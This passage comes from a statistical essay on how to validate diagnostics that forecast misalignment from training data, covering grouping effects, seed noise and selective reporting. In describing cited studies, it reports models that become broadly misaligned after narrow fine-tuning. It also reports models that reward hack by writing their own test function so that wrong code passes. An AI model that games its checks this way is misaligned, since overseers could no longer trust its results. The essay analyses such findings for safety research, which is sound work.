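where $S$ is the total, $B$ the part between groups and $W$ the part within them. The squared distances split in the same way, so $S_{xx} = B_{xx} + W_{xx}$. The share of the variance in $x$ that lies between groups is $\eta^2_x = B_{xx}/S_{xx}$ ("eta squared"). Dividing the first equation by $\sqrt{S_{xx}S_{yy}}$ turns each part into a correlation with a weight in front of it:

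$$r = r_B\sqrt{\eta^2_x\,\eta^2_y} \;+\; r_W\sqrt{(1-\eta^2_x)(1-\eta^2_y)}.$$

Here $r_B$ is the correlation between the group averages, with larger groups counting for more. This weighting usually makes little difference. For Robinson's nine regions, r is 0.946 with it and 0.944 without it. $r_W$ is the correlation among the items after subtracting each group's average.

The formula explains the two numbers in the running example. Every answer has its dataset's score, so all the variance in scores lies between datasets, $\eta^2_x$ is 1, and the second term is zero. Only 2% of the variance in the answers themselves lies between datasets, because even the worst model gives an aligned answer nine times out of ten. The correlation across individual answers is therefore 0.91 × √0.02, or 0.13.

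Some diagnostics give every question or training example its own score, and for these both terms matter. Suppose that $r_B$ is 0.91, that a tenth of the variance in both quantities lies between groups, and that score and outcome are unrelated inside each group. Then

$$r = 0.91 \times 0.1 + 0 \times 0.9 = 0.09.$$

A plot of the group averages would show a strong trend, but you could predict almost nothing about a single item from its score. The plot would look the same if $r_W$ were 0.5, which would make r 0.54, or if $r_W$ were −0.5, which would make r −0.36.

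When both quantities have the same $\eta^2$, the two weights add up to 1 and $r$ is a weighted average of $r_B$ and $r_W$. So if $r_W$ is lower than $r$, $r_B$ has to be higher. Robinson thought $r_W$ was normally lower, because people within one area tend to resemble each other. He also used the formula to explain why nine regions gave stronger correlations than the states did. Merging states puts more varied people into each group, which lowers $\eta^2$, so $r_B$ has to rise to keep $r$ the same. Merging also raises $r_W$, which tends to lower $r_B$, but Robinson found that this effect is smaller.

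### When averaging raises the correlation

If you group items at random, averaging leaves the expected correlation about the same rather than strengthening it. With $m$ items in each group, averaging divides the variances of both quantities and their covariance by $m$, and this factor cancels in the ratio that defines the correlation. When there are few groups, an individual result can still be far from the true correlation. With a true correlation of 0.1 and five random groups, about 95% of studies would get an r between −0.86 and 0.90.

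Grouping by the diagnostic itself, by contrast, can make a weak correlation much larger. Suppose a score correlates at 0.1 with the outcome over 1,000 questions. If we sort the questions by score and average them in five groups of 200, the five averages will typically correlate at about 0.8. Sorting keeps 90% of the variance in the scores between the groups, while averaging 200 outcomes removes nearly all of their noise. With 2,000 questions per group, the correlation would be about 0.97. The trend in such a plot is real, and grouping is a reasonable way to make a weak trend visible. But the plot's r depends mostly on how many questions went into each point, so it is not comparable with an r from single questions.

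Averages can also correlate strongly because a third variable that differs between the groups drives both quantities. This may be happening with the five datasets in the running example if A, B and C come from a textbook publisher and D and E from a web forum. The products in the original calculation of r add up to 21. When the decomposition uses the two sources as groups, 19.5 of the 21 comes from the difference between the publisher and the forum, and only 1.5 from differences among datasets with the same source. The difference between sources therefore contributes 0.85 of the total r of 0.91.

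The extreme version has two clusters and no relation at all inside either of them. Imagine many datasets, half of them harmless and half harmful. Within each half, score and outcome are unrelated, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The harmful half lies four standard deviations higher on both axes. Each cluster's mean is then 2 away from the overall mean, so the variance between clusters is 4, the variance within them is 1, and $\eta^2$ is 4/5 for both quantities. Two points always lie on a line, so $r_B$ is 1, and

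$$r = 1 \times 0.8 + 0 \times 0.2 = 0.8.$$

Two equal clusters that lie $d$ standard deviations apart on both axes produce a correlation of $r = d^2/(d^2+4)$, which is 0.5 when $d = 2$ and 0.9 when $d = 6$.

A study with five datasets from each cluster could easily report r = 0.8 with n = 10. Fisher's interval would be 0.34 to 0.95 and the p-value 0.005, so the result would pass every check on the number of cases. But the diagnostic could be unable to distinguish between two harmful datasets, or between two harmless ones. It would only separate the harmful datasets from the harmless ones, and a team that assembled the datasets that way already knew which were which. Adding harmless controls to a plot, or neutral prompts to a plot of inoculation prompts, can produce this pattern. Computing r separately within each cluster, or subtracting each cluster's mean first, avoids the problem. In a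 small study, the resulting estimate will be very imprecise.

### Ranking datasets and finding bad examples

Developers want to use diagnostics both to choose between datasets and to clean a dataset by deleting its worst examples. Validating a diagnostic on whole datasets gives little evidence about how well it works on individual examples, and vice versa.

A score can rank datasets well and still have $r_W = 0$. For example, it might respond to the informal style of web forums, which every post in a forum dataset shares whether or not its advice is harmful. Suppose one such dataset has 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful, and the team deletes the 200 with the highest scores. It should expect to delete about 20 harmful examples and keep 80, the same as if it had picked the 200 at random. It would do a little better if it pooled all its datasets and deleted the highest scores overall, because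 more of the deletions would fall on the forum data. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues' forecaster worked on new datasets but gave mixed results as a filter.

A detector can also classify individual examples correctly but fail to predict differences between datasets. For example, a detector that tells harmful advice from harmless advice without error could give the same maximum score to three datasets made up entirely of harmful advice, on medicine, finance and car maintenance. If the models trained on them then misbehaved at different rates, the scores could not have predicted which model would be worst.

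*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* shows why judging individual examples may not be enough. The researchers built two datasets from human-written answers to the same chemistry questions on an online forum, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. Models fine-tuned on the downvoted answers became more misaligned, but the upvoted answers also caused broad misalignment. A score for answer quality would have ranked the two datasets correctly, but someone relying on it would presumably have judged the upvoted answers safe.

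Calculating $r_W$ is harder when the items are training examples, because it requires an outcome for each one. In the census, every person had a skin colour and could or could not read. A training example has a score, but the trained model's misbehaviour is an outcome of the whole run, so researchers have to supply an outcome for each example. They could label the examples as harmful or harmless by hand, or measure how the model changes when they leave some of them out. Evaluation questions are easier, because the model answers each one before and after training.

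According to *Assessing and adjusting for bias in ecological analysis using multiple sample datasets*, epidemiologists still draw conclusions about individuals from group data partly because data on individuals are often unavailable. A team that averaged its own item scores to get a group score doesn't have that reason, because it already has the item scores and can at least publish them.

### Correlating question by question

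*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* treats each question as one case in much of its analysis. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen models on narrow datasets such as insecure code or risky financial advice. They collected 50 or 100 answers to each evaluation question, and a language model graded each answer's harmlessness from 0 to 100. For each fine-tuned model, they then calculated one correlation across questions to see whether those that drew harmful answers from it also drew harmful answers from the plain pretrained model, the version before any instruction or safety training.

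| Evaluation questions | Number of questions | Fine-tuned models | Average r | Models with p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General user questions | 1,414 | 5 | 0.30 | 60% |
| Questions about harmful topics | 320 | 7 | 0.30 | 86% |
| Original emergent-misalignment questions | 24 | 16 | 0.28 | 0% |

The average correlation is nearly the same in all three rows, so the last column does not show that the relation vanishes on the original 24 questions. The rows differ in the correlation required for p < 0.01, which is about 0.07 with 1,414 questions, 0.14 with 320 and 0.52 with 24. A correlation of 0.30 is also rather weak, since it accounts for 9% of the variance between questions.

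The researchers got better predictions from the models' internal activations. They took the activations for each question before fine-tuning, measured how strongly these pointed in each of 150 random directions, and fitted a regression to predict the question's harmlessness score after fine-tuning. On questions not used in the fitting, the regression explained between 22% and 52% of the variance, depending on the dataset, the questions and the model that supplied the activations. For the general questions, its typical error was about 20 points, compared with about 26 from guessing the average every time.

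These results are fairly good evidence that a question's properties before training help determine how a model will answer it afterwards. But they can't help anyone choose between datasets, because each correlation comes from a single run with a single dataset, and r doesn't depend on the average score. If another dataset lowered the score of every question by 30 points, the correlation would be the same. The paper points out that the questions' properties can't be the full explanation, because if they were, models fine-tuned on different datasets would score nearly the same on every question, and they don't.

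All the models in this part of the study belong to the Qwen family, and the researchers say that they should test others.

One experiment in the paper does use runs as the cases. The researchers fine-tuned one model on the financial advice many times, changing only how the learning rate varied during training, and correlated each run's final training loss with its average alignment score. Training loss measures how badly the model fits the training data. It is known only after training, so it is not a diagnostic in the sense used here. Across the same runs, r for the questions about harmful topics was 0.44 when they averaged over 24 questions, 0.35 over 50, 0.68 over 100 and 0.84 over all 320. Most of the rise probably comes from noise cancelling out in larger averages, but the choice of questions matters too, since the 24 original emergent-misalignment questions alone gave 0.83.

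### Redrawing the groups

A correlation between averages also depends on where the groups are divided. Suppose a team has six equal-sized batches of evaluation questions, with average scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and misalignment rates of 4, 1, 5, 2, 6 and 3%. The correlation across the six batches is r = 0.2. The team wants to report three topics, so it merges the batches in pairs.

| Batches merged | Scores of the three groups | Rates of the three groups (%) | r |
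|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6 | 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 | 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 1 |
| 1 with 3, 2 with 5, 4 with 6 | 2, 3.5, 5 | 4.5, 3.5, 2.5 | −1 |

The same questions and answers can yield a perfect positive or a perfect negative correlation, depending on which batches count as one topic.

I chose these numbers to be extreme, but real data can behave in a similar way.

Geographers have studied this effect for decades as the modifiable areal unit problem. In the 1970s Stan Openshaw correlated the Republican vote in Iowa's 99 counties with the share of older residents, then merged the counties in thousands of ways. In a recent rerun, the correlation across counties was 0.22. Over 1,000 random groupings of the counties into six connected zones, it ranged from −0.36 to 0.99.

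Mennis (2019) explains in *Problems of Scale and Zoning* that using fewer, larger units tends to raise correlations because it smooths out local variation. Mennis separates this from the effect of moving the boundaries while keeping the number of units the same. Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025) found in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science* that regression results also change with the units, in both randomly generated and real data.

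The 24 original questions in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* show the same thing on a small scale. They are eight questions, each asked in three formats: plain, with a request to answer in JSON (a data format), and with a template for the answer. The paper lists all 24 pairs of scores for one model fine-tuned on insecure code, so we can average them in different ways.

| Averaging | Points | r |
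|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | −0.11 |
| Over the three formats of each question | 8 | 0.31 |
| Over the eight questions in each format | 3 | −0.47 |

The sign of the correlation depends on the grouping because the formats affected the two models differently. The pretrained model scored about 98 with the template and 88 otherwise, while the fine-tuned model did best with JSON. Averaging over formats removes these differences and leaves a weak positive relation across questions. None of the three correlations is distinguishable from zero, so they are no evidence for or against a relation. But a researcher who tried all three groupings and reported only the one with r = 0.31 would mislead readers.

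Mennis recommends repeating an analysis with several sets of units. He notes that a relation that appears at only one scale isn't necessarily false, since it may show the scale at which the process operates. For a diagnostic, this means reporting r for the groups as the researchers first defined them, and again after splitting or merging them in any way that seems equally natural.

### When the group correlation is the right one

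Defenders of group-level correlations reply that decisions are often about groups, and that a correlation between groups is then the one needed. *Ecological Correlation* cites Lubinski and Humphreys, who made this argument in 1996, and gives the example of smoking. Comparing smoking and lung cancer rates across groups is more useful for understanding what smoking does to public health than correlating the two across individual smokers. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* likewise criticises the belief that associations between individuals are always closer to the truth.

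Robinson's own data support the reply to some extent. *Revisiting Robinson* (Subramanian, Jones and colleagues, 2009) reanalysed the 1930 census with a model that included both people and states. The states' racial and immigrant makeup could not account for the large differences in illiteracy between them. Laws that segregated schools had a strong effect, especially on black residents. These laws apply to whole states, so a researcher who looks only at individuals will miss them. Subramanian and colleagues call this the individualistic fallacy and consider it as dangerous as the ecological one.

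The argument applies quite well to fine-tuning. A developer who buys one of two datasets will train on all of it, so the resulting misbehaviour comes from the whole dataset. Examples may also have effects together that none of them has alone. If the correlation of 0.91 across datasets is real, the correlation of only 0.09 across single examples matters little for this decision.

A developer who relies on the correlation across datasets has to accept the wide interval that comes with n = 5. The groups in the validation should also resemble the ones the developer will choose between. If the validation compared harmless datasets with harmful ones, but the developer is choosing between two that both look harmless, the relevant correlation is the one among harmless datasets. A developer who first applies the score to whole datasets and later uses it to delete single examples needs new evidence,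 because the earlier correlation was measured across datasets rather than examples.

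## How random seeds and noisy measurement limit the result

The 9% misalignment rate for dataset D comes from one model that the team trained once. A second model, trained on D with another seed and asked the same 200 questions, might give 6% or 13%. This noise weakens the correlation between even a perfect diagnostic and its outcomes, which limits how strong a correlation anyone should expect. If a new seed typically moves the rates by 3 points, the correlation of 0.91 in the running example is well above that limit.

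### Answers, graders and training runs

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer a question well once and badly the next time. If the model's true rate of misaligned answers is $p$ and the team collects $m$ independent answers, the measured rate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. For dataset D, with $p = 0.09$ and $m = 200$, that is 2.0 percentage points. With 2,000 answers it would be 0.6 percentage points.

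The grader, usually another language model, adds its own errors. Schreiber and Goldstein had two models grade the same 100 sentence completions from 0 to 10. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded them repeatedly, it gave 94% of them the same score every time. But GPT-4.1-mini's scores differed from Claude's by 2.27 points on average. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.63, just below the conventional minimum of 0.667. Grading repeatedly with the same model therefore makes the grades look more reliable than they are.

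Grader errors distort a correlation when they depend on the dataset. A grader that is equally harsh on every model doesn't change r, because it shifts every score by the same amount. But if a grader mistakes the curt style of a web forum for hostility, every model trained on forum data will look worse than it is, and asking more questions or training with more seeds won't correct the error. A second grader might reveal it.

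Testing on more questions doesn't remove the noise from the training seed, which can be large. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and tried to explain why some training recipes scored better than others. When they trained one recipe three times, changing only the seed, it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than any of the differences they had been interpreting. The usual error bar, which accounts only for the choice of the 1,000 test questions, was ±3.4 points. They calculated that they would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe to detect their largest effect reliably. Three seeds also give only a rough estimate of the noise. The standard deviation of the scores is 4.4 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 28 points if the noise is normal.

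In *Projected Distillation* (2026), three models trained on mathematics with different seeds scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on the same test. Drawing new answers from one fixed model typically changed its scores on the larger tests by only 0.006.

Misalignment rates can vary just as much. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open models that learned to reward hack, then tested them for broader misbehaviour. One recipe taught a 7-billion-parameter model about the loopholes through invented documents. On an evaluation called Frame Colleague, its misalignment rate was 65% with seed 1 and 39% with seed 2. A second recipe also described the loopholes in the prompt, and its rates were 44% and 71%. A study that used only one of these seeds could have found either recipe worse, depending on the seed. The researchers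 chose by hand most of the checkpoints they tested, which may have added some of the variation.

Apparent differences between seeds can come mostly from measurement noise. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) labelled training problems by their difficulty for a model and tested whether the labels held up under a different seed. The overlap between independently trained models was 0.751, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. Drawing new answers from the same model gave an overlap of 0.798, so sampling alone reproduced about 81% of the apparent disagreement between seeds. Sampling probably mattered much more for these labels than it does for a misalignment rate because each label rested on few answers, while a misalignment rate averages over a whole set of questions.

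In the running example, suppose the measured rate has a standard deviation of 3 points, or a variance of 9, when the team repeatedly trains a new model on the same dataset and questions it. With 200 answers per model, the sampling of answers contributes about 2.6 of that variance on average, and training contributes the other 6.4, ignoring any noise from the grader. Collecting 1,000 answers per dataset from one model would reduce the noise variance from 9 to 6.9, while collecting 200 answers from each of five models would reduce it to 1.8.

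### Reliability and the highest correlation to expect

Reliability is the share of the variance in measured outcomes that comes from real differences between cases. The five rates in the running example have a variance of 53.2/4 = 13.3. If 9 of that is noise, the other 4.3 comes from real differences between the datasets, and the reliability is 4.3/13.3 = 0.32.

The effect on the correlation follows from how noise enters the formula for r. Write each measured outcome as $y = y^* + e$, where $y^*$ is the average over all possible seeds and $e$ is noise unrelated to anything else. The noise doesn't change the expected covariance between score and outcome, because it goes up as often as down for any given score. But it does increase the variance of $y$, from $\text{Var}(y^*)$ to $\text{Var}(y^*)/R_y$, where $R_y$ is the reliability. The same holds for noise in the diagnostic, with reliability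 $R_x$. Since r is the covariance divided by the square root of the two variances,

$$r_{\text{expected}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_x R_y}.$$

Charles Spearman published this result in 1904. Statisticians call the shrinkage attenuation. For small samples the formula is approximate.

Many diagnostics give the same value every time for a given dataset and starting model, so we can take their reliability, $R_x$, as 1. A perfect diagnostic should then show a correlation of about √0.32 = 0.57 with the five measured rates. If the team computed the score from a random sample of training examples and the score's reliability was only 0.8, the expected correlation would fall to 0.51.

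Averaging over $K$ seeds divides the noise variance by $K$:

| Seeds per dataset | Noise variance | Reliability | Expected r, perfect diagnostic | Expected r, true correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

The team observed a correlation of 0.91 with one seed per dataset. Even a perfect diagnostic would average that high only with about ten seeds per dataset. With five cases and the noise from using one seed, a perfect diagnostic would give 0.91 or more in roughly one study out of ten. The result doesn't refute the diagnostic, but it is partly luck, and repeating the study with new seeds would probably give a lower correlation.

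The scatter around the fitted line leads to the same conclusion without relying on reliability. The five rates have a standard deviation of 1.7 points around the line. If training a new model moves each rate by about 3 points, the rates shouldn't lie that close to any line, even the true one. Either the noise happened to vary with the scores, or 3 points is too high an estimate of the noise. A team can find out which by training models with more seeds on the same five datasets.

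Low reliability also makes a weak result hard to interpret. If a study uses single seeds and finds r = 0.4, the diagnostic might be mediocre, or it might be excellent but measured against noisy outcomes. More seeds would help distinguish these cases.

### Why the noise can't simply be divided out

Inverting Spearman's formula by dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_x R_y}$ can give a value above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. In the running example, it gives 0.91/0.57 = 1.60.

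Reliability must itself be estimated, and five cases give a very poor estimate. Even if the team knew that the noise variance was exactly 9, the 95% interval for the total variance would run from 4.8 to 110, which allows any reliability from 0 to 0.92. In practice the team must estimate the noise too, by training at least two models per dataset and comparing the differences between seeds with the differences between datasets. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) gives an exact formula for how often the resulting reliability estimate is zero or negative when the noise is normal. With five datasets and the noise in the running example, this happens 27% of the time with two seeds per dataset and 12% of the time with five. An estimate slightly above zero is arguably worse, because dividing by its square root can make the corrected correlation enormous.

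Li and Ni used two training seeds to correlate two measures of how difficult images are for a classifier, separately for 100 classes of about 500 images each. The corrected correlation had an absolute value above 1 in 70 classes, and the largest was about 24,000. They also proved that the corrected correlation has infinite mean squared error under fairly general conditions, even if researchers use separate seeds to estimate the correlation and the reliabilities.

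Their alternative is to correct only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and to divide by the reliabilities' upper confidence limits instead of their estimates. In a simulation with 500 cases, this cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With 20 cases, the method left the observed correlation uncorrected 94% of the time. For five datasets with two seeds each, at the noise level of the running example, the outcome's reliability alone would fail the significance test about 73% of the time.

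A confidence interval for the corrected correlation is also hard to get. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) found that the most common method, which treats the reliabilities as known, performs badly with fewer than 400 cases and is "horrible" with fewer than 200. The method Moss proposes gives wide intervals. For an observed correlation of 0.20 over 100 cases, with reliabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, the corrected correlation is 0.40 and the 95% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.996. A study of five datasets is better off reporting the observed r with the seed standard deviation, and letting readers work out the ceiling.

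Both the formula and the correction also require that the errors in the diagnostic and the outcome be unrelated. If one grader scores both, or one odd batch of questions affects both, the shared errors can raise r instead of lowering it. Li and Ni found that the errors of their two difficulty measures correlated at 0.28 when both came from the same training run. In a simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 added 0.15 to the estimate. Computing the diagnostic before training prevents errors from a shared training seed, but not errors from a shared grader.

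### SimHack and its ten runs per recipe

The SimHack study has enough repeated runs to measure the ceiling. Deng and colleagues trained models to solve programming problems by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. In the main environment, they told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution, but they didn't show it the function. The model could therefore write its own version that approved a wrong solution. The outcome is the onset of hacking, which they define as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks.

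SimHack doesn't simulate the network. It keeps three probabilities for every training problem, for a correct solution, a hack and anything else, and works as follows:

1. Estimate the starting probabilities from attempts by the model before training.
2. Take the problems that the recipe schedules for the next step and draw behaviours at random from their probabilities, one for each attempt.
3. Update the probabilities for all problems, including those that were not in the batch.
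4. Repeat the last two steps until the end of the run and record the onset.

The update acts on Δ, the amount that training has added to the log-odds of a behaviour on a problem. Apart from some smoothing, it is

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta\,(A_t \Delta_t + b_t),$$

where η follows the learning rate. $A_t$ strengthens or weakens tendencies that already exist, and $b_t$ adds new ones. Both depend on the behaviours drawn at that step, weighted by how much reward each earned compared with other attempts at the same problem. A rewarded hack on one problem can therefore make hacks more likely on others. The simulator learns the size of these effects from finished runs.

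Deng and colleagues collected 325 runs with 33 recipes, which took about 9,000 hours of processor time. For the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, all using the same recipe. They then predicted the onset for eight recipes on a model with 4 billion parameters. The recipes differed in the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem or the learning rate. Each recipe had ten real runs with different seeds and 100 simulated runs.

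For comparison, they split each recipe's ten real runs into two halves and used one half to predict the other. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the results.

| Prediction of five real runs | SimHack | Five other real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Loss for the early end of the range (20th percentile) | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| Rank correlation across the eight recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

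SimHack, a simulator fitted to a smaller model, predicts the median of five real runs better (0.85) than another five real runs of the same recipe do (0.67). Five runs give a noisy median, while 100 simulated runs average out nearly all of the simulator's own randomness. The 0.67 mostly measures how noisy the real medians are. If a five-run median has reliability R, two such medians should correlate at √(R × R) = R. R is therefore about 0.67, and a perfect forecast should correlate with a five-run median at about √0.67 = 0.82. SimHack's 0.85 is slightly above that ceiling. The comparison is rough, because Spearman's formula is meant for averages and Pearson's r, not for medians and ranks. Still, SimHack did about as well as this test allows, and the test couldn't distinguish it from a better simulator.

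The same arithmetic gives a reliability of about 0.29 for a single run, close to the 0.32 in the running example. If Deng and colleagues had trained each recipe only once, the expected correlation between a perfect forecast and the results would have been only 0.53.

For eight recipes, Fisher's interval, with a standard error widened for ranks to $\sqrt{(1+\rho^2/2)/(n-3)}$, is 0.24 to 0.98.

One of the eight recipes may also have been too easy to predict. For the recipe with a reduced learning rate, SimHack and the five real runs both have an error of exactly zero. Runs that never reach the onset are counted as reaching it at the last step, so probably neither the real nor the simulated runs reached it. Without this recipe, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs. If this recipe also ranked last in both lists, the rank correlation across the other seven would be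 about 0.78, with an interval that just includes zero.

Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose the order of training problems. They designed several orders by hand to delay hacking, then trained on the four that looked best in simulation. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders. Across all eight orders, simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.97. This tests an intervention, but they report real training only for the designs that looked best in simulation, so the rejected ones might have delayed hacking too.

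The method also uses fairly little compute. The ten small runs took about 133 processor-hours in total, while a single run of the larger model took about 49.

### The initial hacking rate as a predictor

Deng and colleagues found that a much simpler diagnostic, the share of attempts that are hacks before training starts, does not determine the onset. Some models that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach the 50% mark, and some that hardly hacked at first got there quickly. In their main test, the initial rate couldn't have ranked the eight recipes because all of them started from the same model.

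Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) gives a more favourable result. The company trained a one-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. The company tried six words, apparently with one run each, and counted the training steps until half of the stories contained the rewarded word.

| Secret word | Share of stories before training | Steps to 50% |
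|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

The rarer the word, the longer the takeover, with no exceptions. "Whisper" shouldn't really count, because it was above 50% before training began. A perfect ranking of the other five words has a two-sided p-value of 0.017, which is fairly good evidence of an association. The order of "copper" and "ocean", which are one step apart, could easily change with another seed.

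The two results are compatible because Prime Intellect varied the word but not the recipe in this experiment, while Deng and colleagues varied both. When Prime Intellect kept another secret word, "silver", and changed only the difficulty and scoring of the visible task, the time to 50% ranged from 38 to 77 steps. The initial rate therefore seems informative when everything else is equal, but that is rarely true for a developer choosing between recipes. Counterexamples like those of Deng and colleagues show that the initial rate isn't enough to predict the onset, but they don't measure how strongly the two correlate. Prime Intellect also warns against treating a low rate as safe, since "Tuesday" was in 47.7% of stories by step 100 and still rising.

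### Emergent misalignment in thirteen models

Seeds matter in a different way in the replication of emergent misalignment by Schreiber and Goldstein. They fine-tuned each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, and then had it complete 240 unfinished sentences three times each. The outcome is the difference between the two versions in average alignment, on a scale from 0 to 10. They did this with two seeds for nearly all of the 12 open models and called the misalignment consistent if the difference was significant for both. Only two models qualified. Three others had a significant difference with one seed:

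| Model | Difference, first seed | Difference, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Counting only two of 12 models as consistent makes the results look more erratic than they are. Llama-3.1-70B was not counted because its first seed had a p-value of 0.051, though its average difference was larger than Qwen3-235B's. Another model could not be counted because it has a result for only one seed. For the 11 models with both seeds, the published differences give a seed standard deviation of about 0.5 points and a reliability of 0.91 for the two-seed average. The ceiling for a correlation with this outcome is therefore about 0.95. Reliability is this high partly because the models differ so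 much from each other, and it falls to 0.84 without DeepSeek-V3.1, the most extreme model.

The number of models is the weaker point. Schreiber and Goldstein report that larger models became more misaligned, with r = 0.67 and p = 0.012. This correlation has 13 points because it includes OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose size of 200 billion parameters is an outside estimate. The 95% confidence interval, by Fisher's method, is 0.19 to 0.89. With size on a logarithmic scale, the published averages give a somewhat higher correlation of about 0.75, with an interval of 0.35 to 0.92. In either case, some relation with size is likely, but its strength is very uncertain.

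Much of the correlation comes from the four models with 200 billion parameters or more. Among the other nine, r is about 0.34, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.82. Two of the four largest are versions of the same DeepSeek model, so they aren't fully independent. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the largest models or differences between model families could be driving the result. They also fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice and found a correlation of 0.90 with size. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't specific to code, but the models were largely the same, so something else about the large ones could still explain it.

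They also tested the model's initial alignment, a score that a developer could compute before training. Models with higher initial alignment lost more of it when fine-tuned on insecure code (r = −0.60, p = 0.002). That p-value fits 23 points, the number of combinations of model and seed, so two seeds of one model seem to have counted as separate cases. The 95% confidence interval is −0.81 to −0.25 with 23 cases and −0.87 to −0.04 with 12. Initial alignment barely predicted the difference between the insecure and secure versions (r = −0.15), so it may show which models are sensitive to fine-tuning in general, but not which ones will develop emergent misalignment.

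## Choices made after seeing the data

The p-value of 0.032 in the running example is correct only if the team chose one score, one outcome and one analysis before seeing any results. In practice, researchers have many options, and several are often equally easy to defend.

| Choice | Options a team might defend |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Similarity of activations, a classifier's average score, a language model's forecast |
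| Model layer | Any of the 28 layers in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model |
| Outcome measure | Share of misaligned answers, or average alignment score |
| Training checkpoint | The end of training, or the saved copy that behaved worst |
| Transformation | Raw rates, logarithms or ranks |
| Grouping | Five datasets, or two sources |
| Exclusion | All datasets, or only those whose models stayed coherent |

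Even with only two options each, the seven choices allow 2⁷ = 128 analyses of the same five points, and a single choice can change the result. Suppose dataset C's model gave more incoherent answers than the others, so the team has a defensible reason to exclude it. Excluding C raises r from 0.91 to 0.99 and lowers the p-value from 0.032 to 0.007, even though only four points remain. The reason may be good, but the team probably looked for it because C was the point furthest from the line.

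A team that ran only one analysis still has this problem if it would have chosen a different analysis had the data points looked different.

### How often a useless diagnostic passes

With five cases, a correlation needs an |r| of at least 0.88 to reach p = 0.05. A diagnostic unrelated to the outcome reaches that threshold in 5% of studies. If a team tries 20 such diagnostics, all unrelated to each other, the chance that at least one reaches it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The strongest of the 20 correlations will be at least as large as the running example's 0.91 just under half the time. These figures include negative correlations, because a team can reverse the score and present it as a measure of safety.

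Most tries are not independent, though. Each layer of a model works on the output of the layer before it, so neighbouring layers tend to give similar scores. If 20 layers formed four blocks with nearly identical scores inside each block, the team would effectively have four tries, and the chance of a false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. That is well below the 64% for 20 independent tries, but still almost four times the nominal 5%.

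Suppose the scores in the running example come from layer 16, and layer 17 ranks the datasets the same way except that it swaps B and C. If the rates are pure noise, layer 16 alone reaches a ρ of 0.9 in either direction in 10 of their 120 possible orders (8.3%, as in the earlier permutation test). At least one of the two layers reaches it in 16 orders (13.3%). For two unrelated layers, the chance would be about 16%, so even this close resemblance removes only part of the extra risk from trying a second layer.

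### Why significant correlations are too high

Selection also distorts the correlations published for diagnostics that partly work. If the true correlation is 0.5 and each study has five cases, only about one study in eight reaches significance. The significant correlations in the right direction are all at least 0.88 and average about 0.93. Readers who saw only these would conclude that the diagnostic accounts for more than three quarters of the variance in outcomes, when it accounts for one quarter.

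For a true correlation of 0.1, about one study in 19 reaches significance, and a third of those have the wrong sign. If only the significant results are published, a third of the published correlations will have the wrong sign, even if no individual team does anything wrong.

### "Significant despite the small sample"

Some researchers argue instead that if a result is significant in a small sample, the effect must be strong. The neuroscientist Karl Friston made this argument for brain imaging in a partly satirical 2012 guide for reviewers, and recommended samples of 16 to 32 people. Yarkoni (2012) quotes the argument and rejects it in *Sixteen is not magic*.

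If two studies have the same p-value, the smaller one must have the larger observed correlation. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a correlation of 0.88 with five cases and 0.28 with 50. If strong diagnostics were common, a significant result from five cases would usually come from a strong one.

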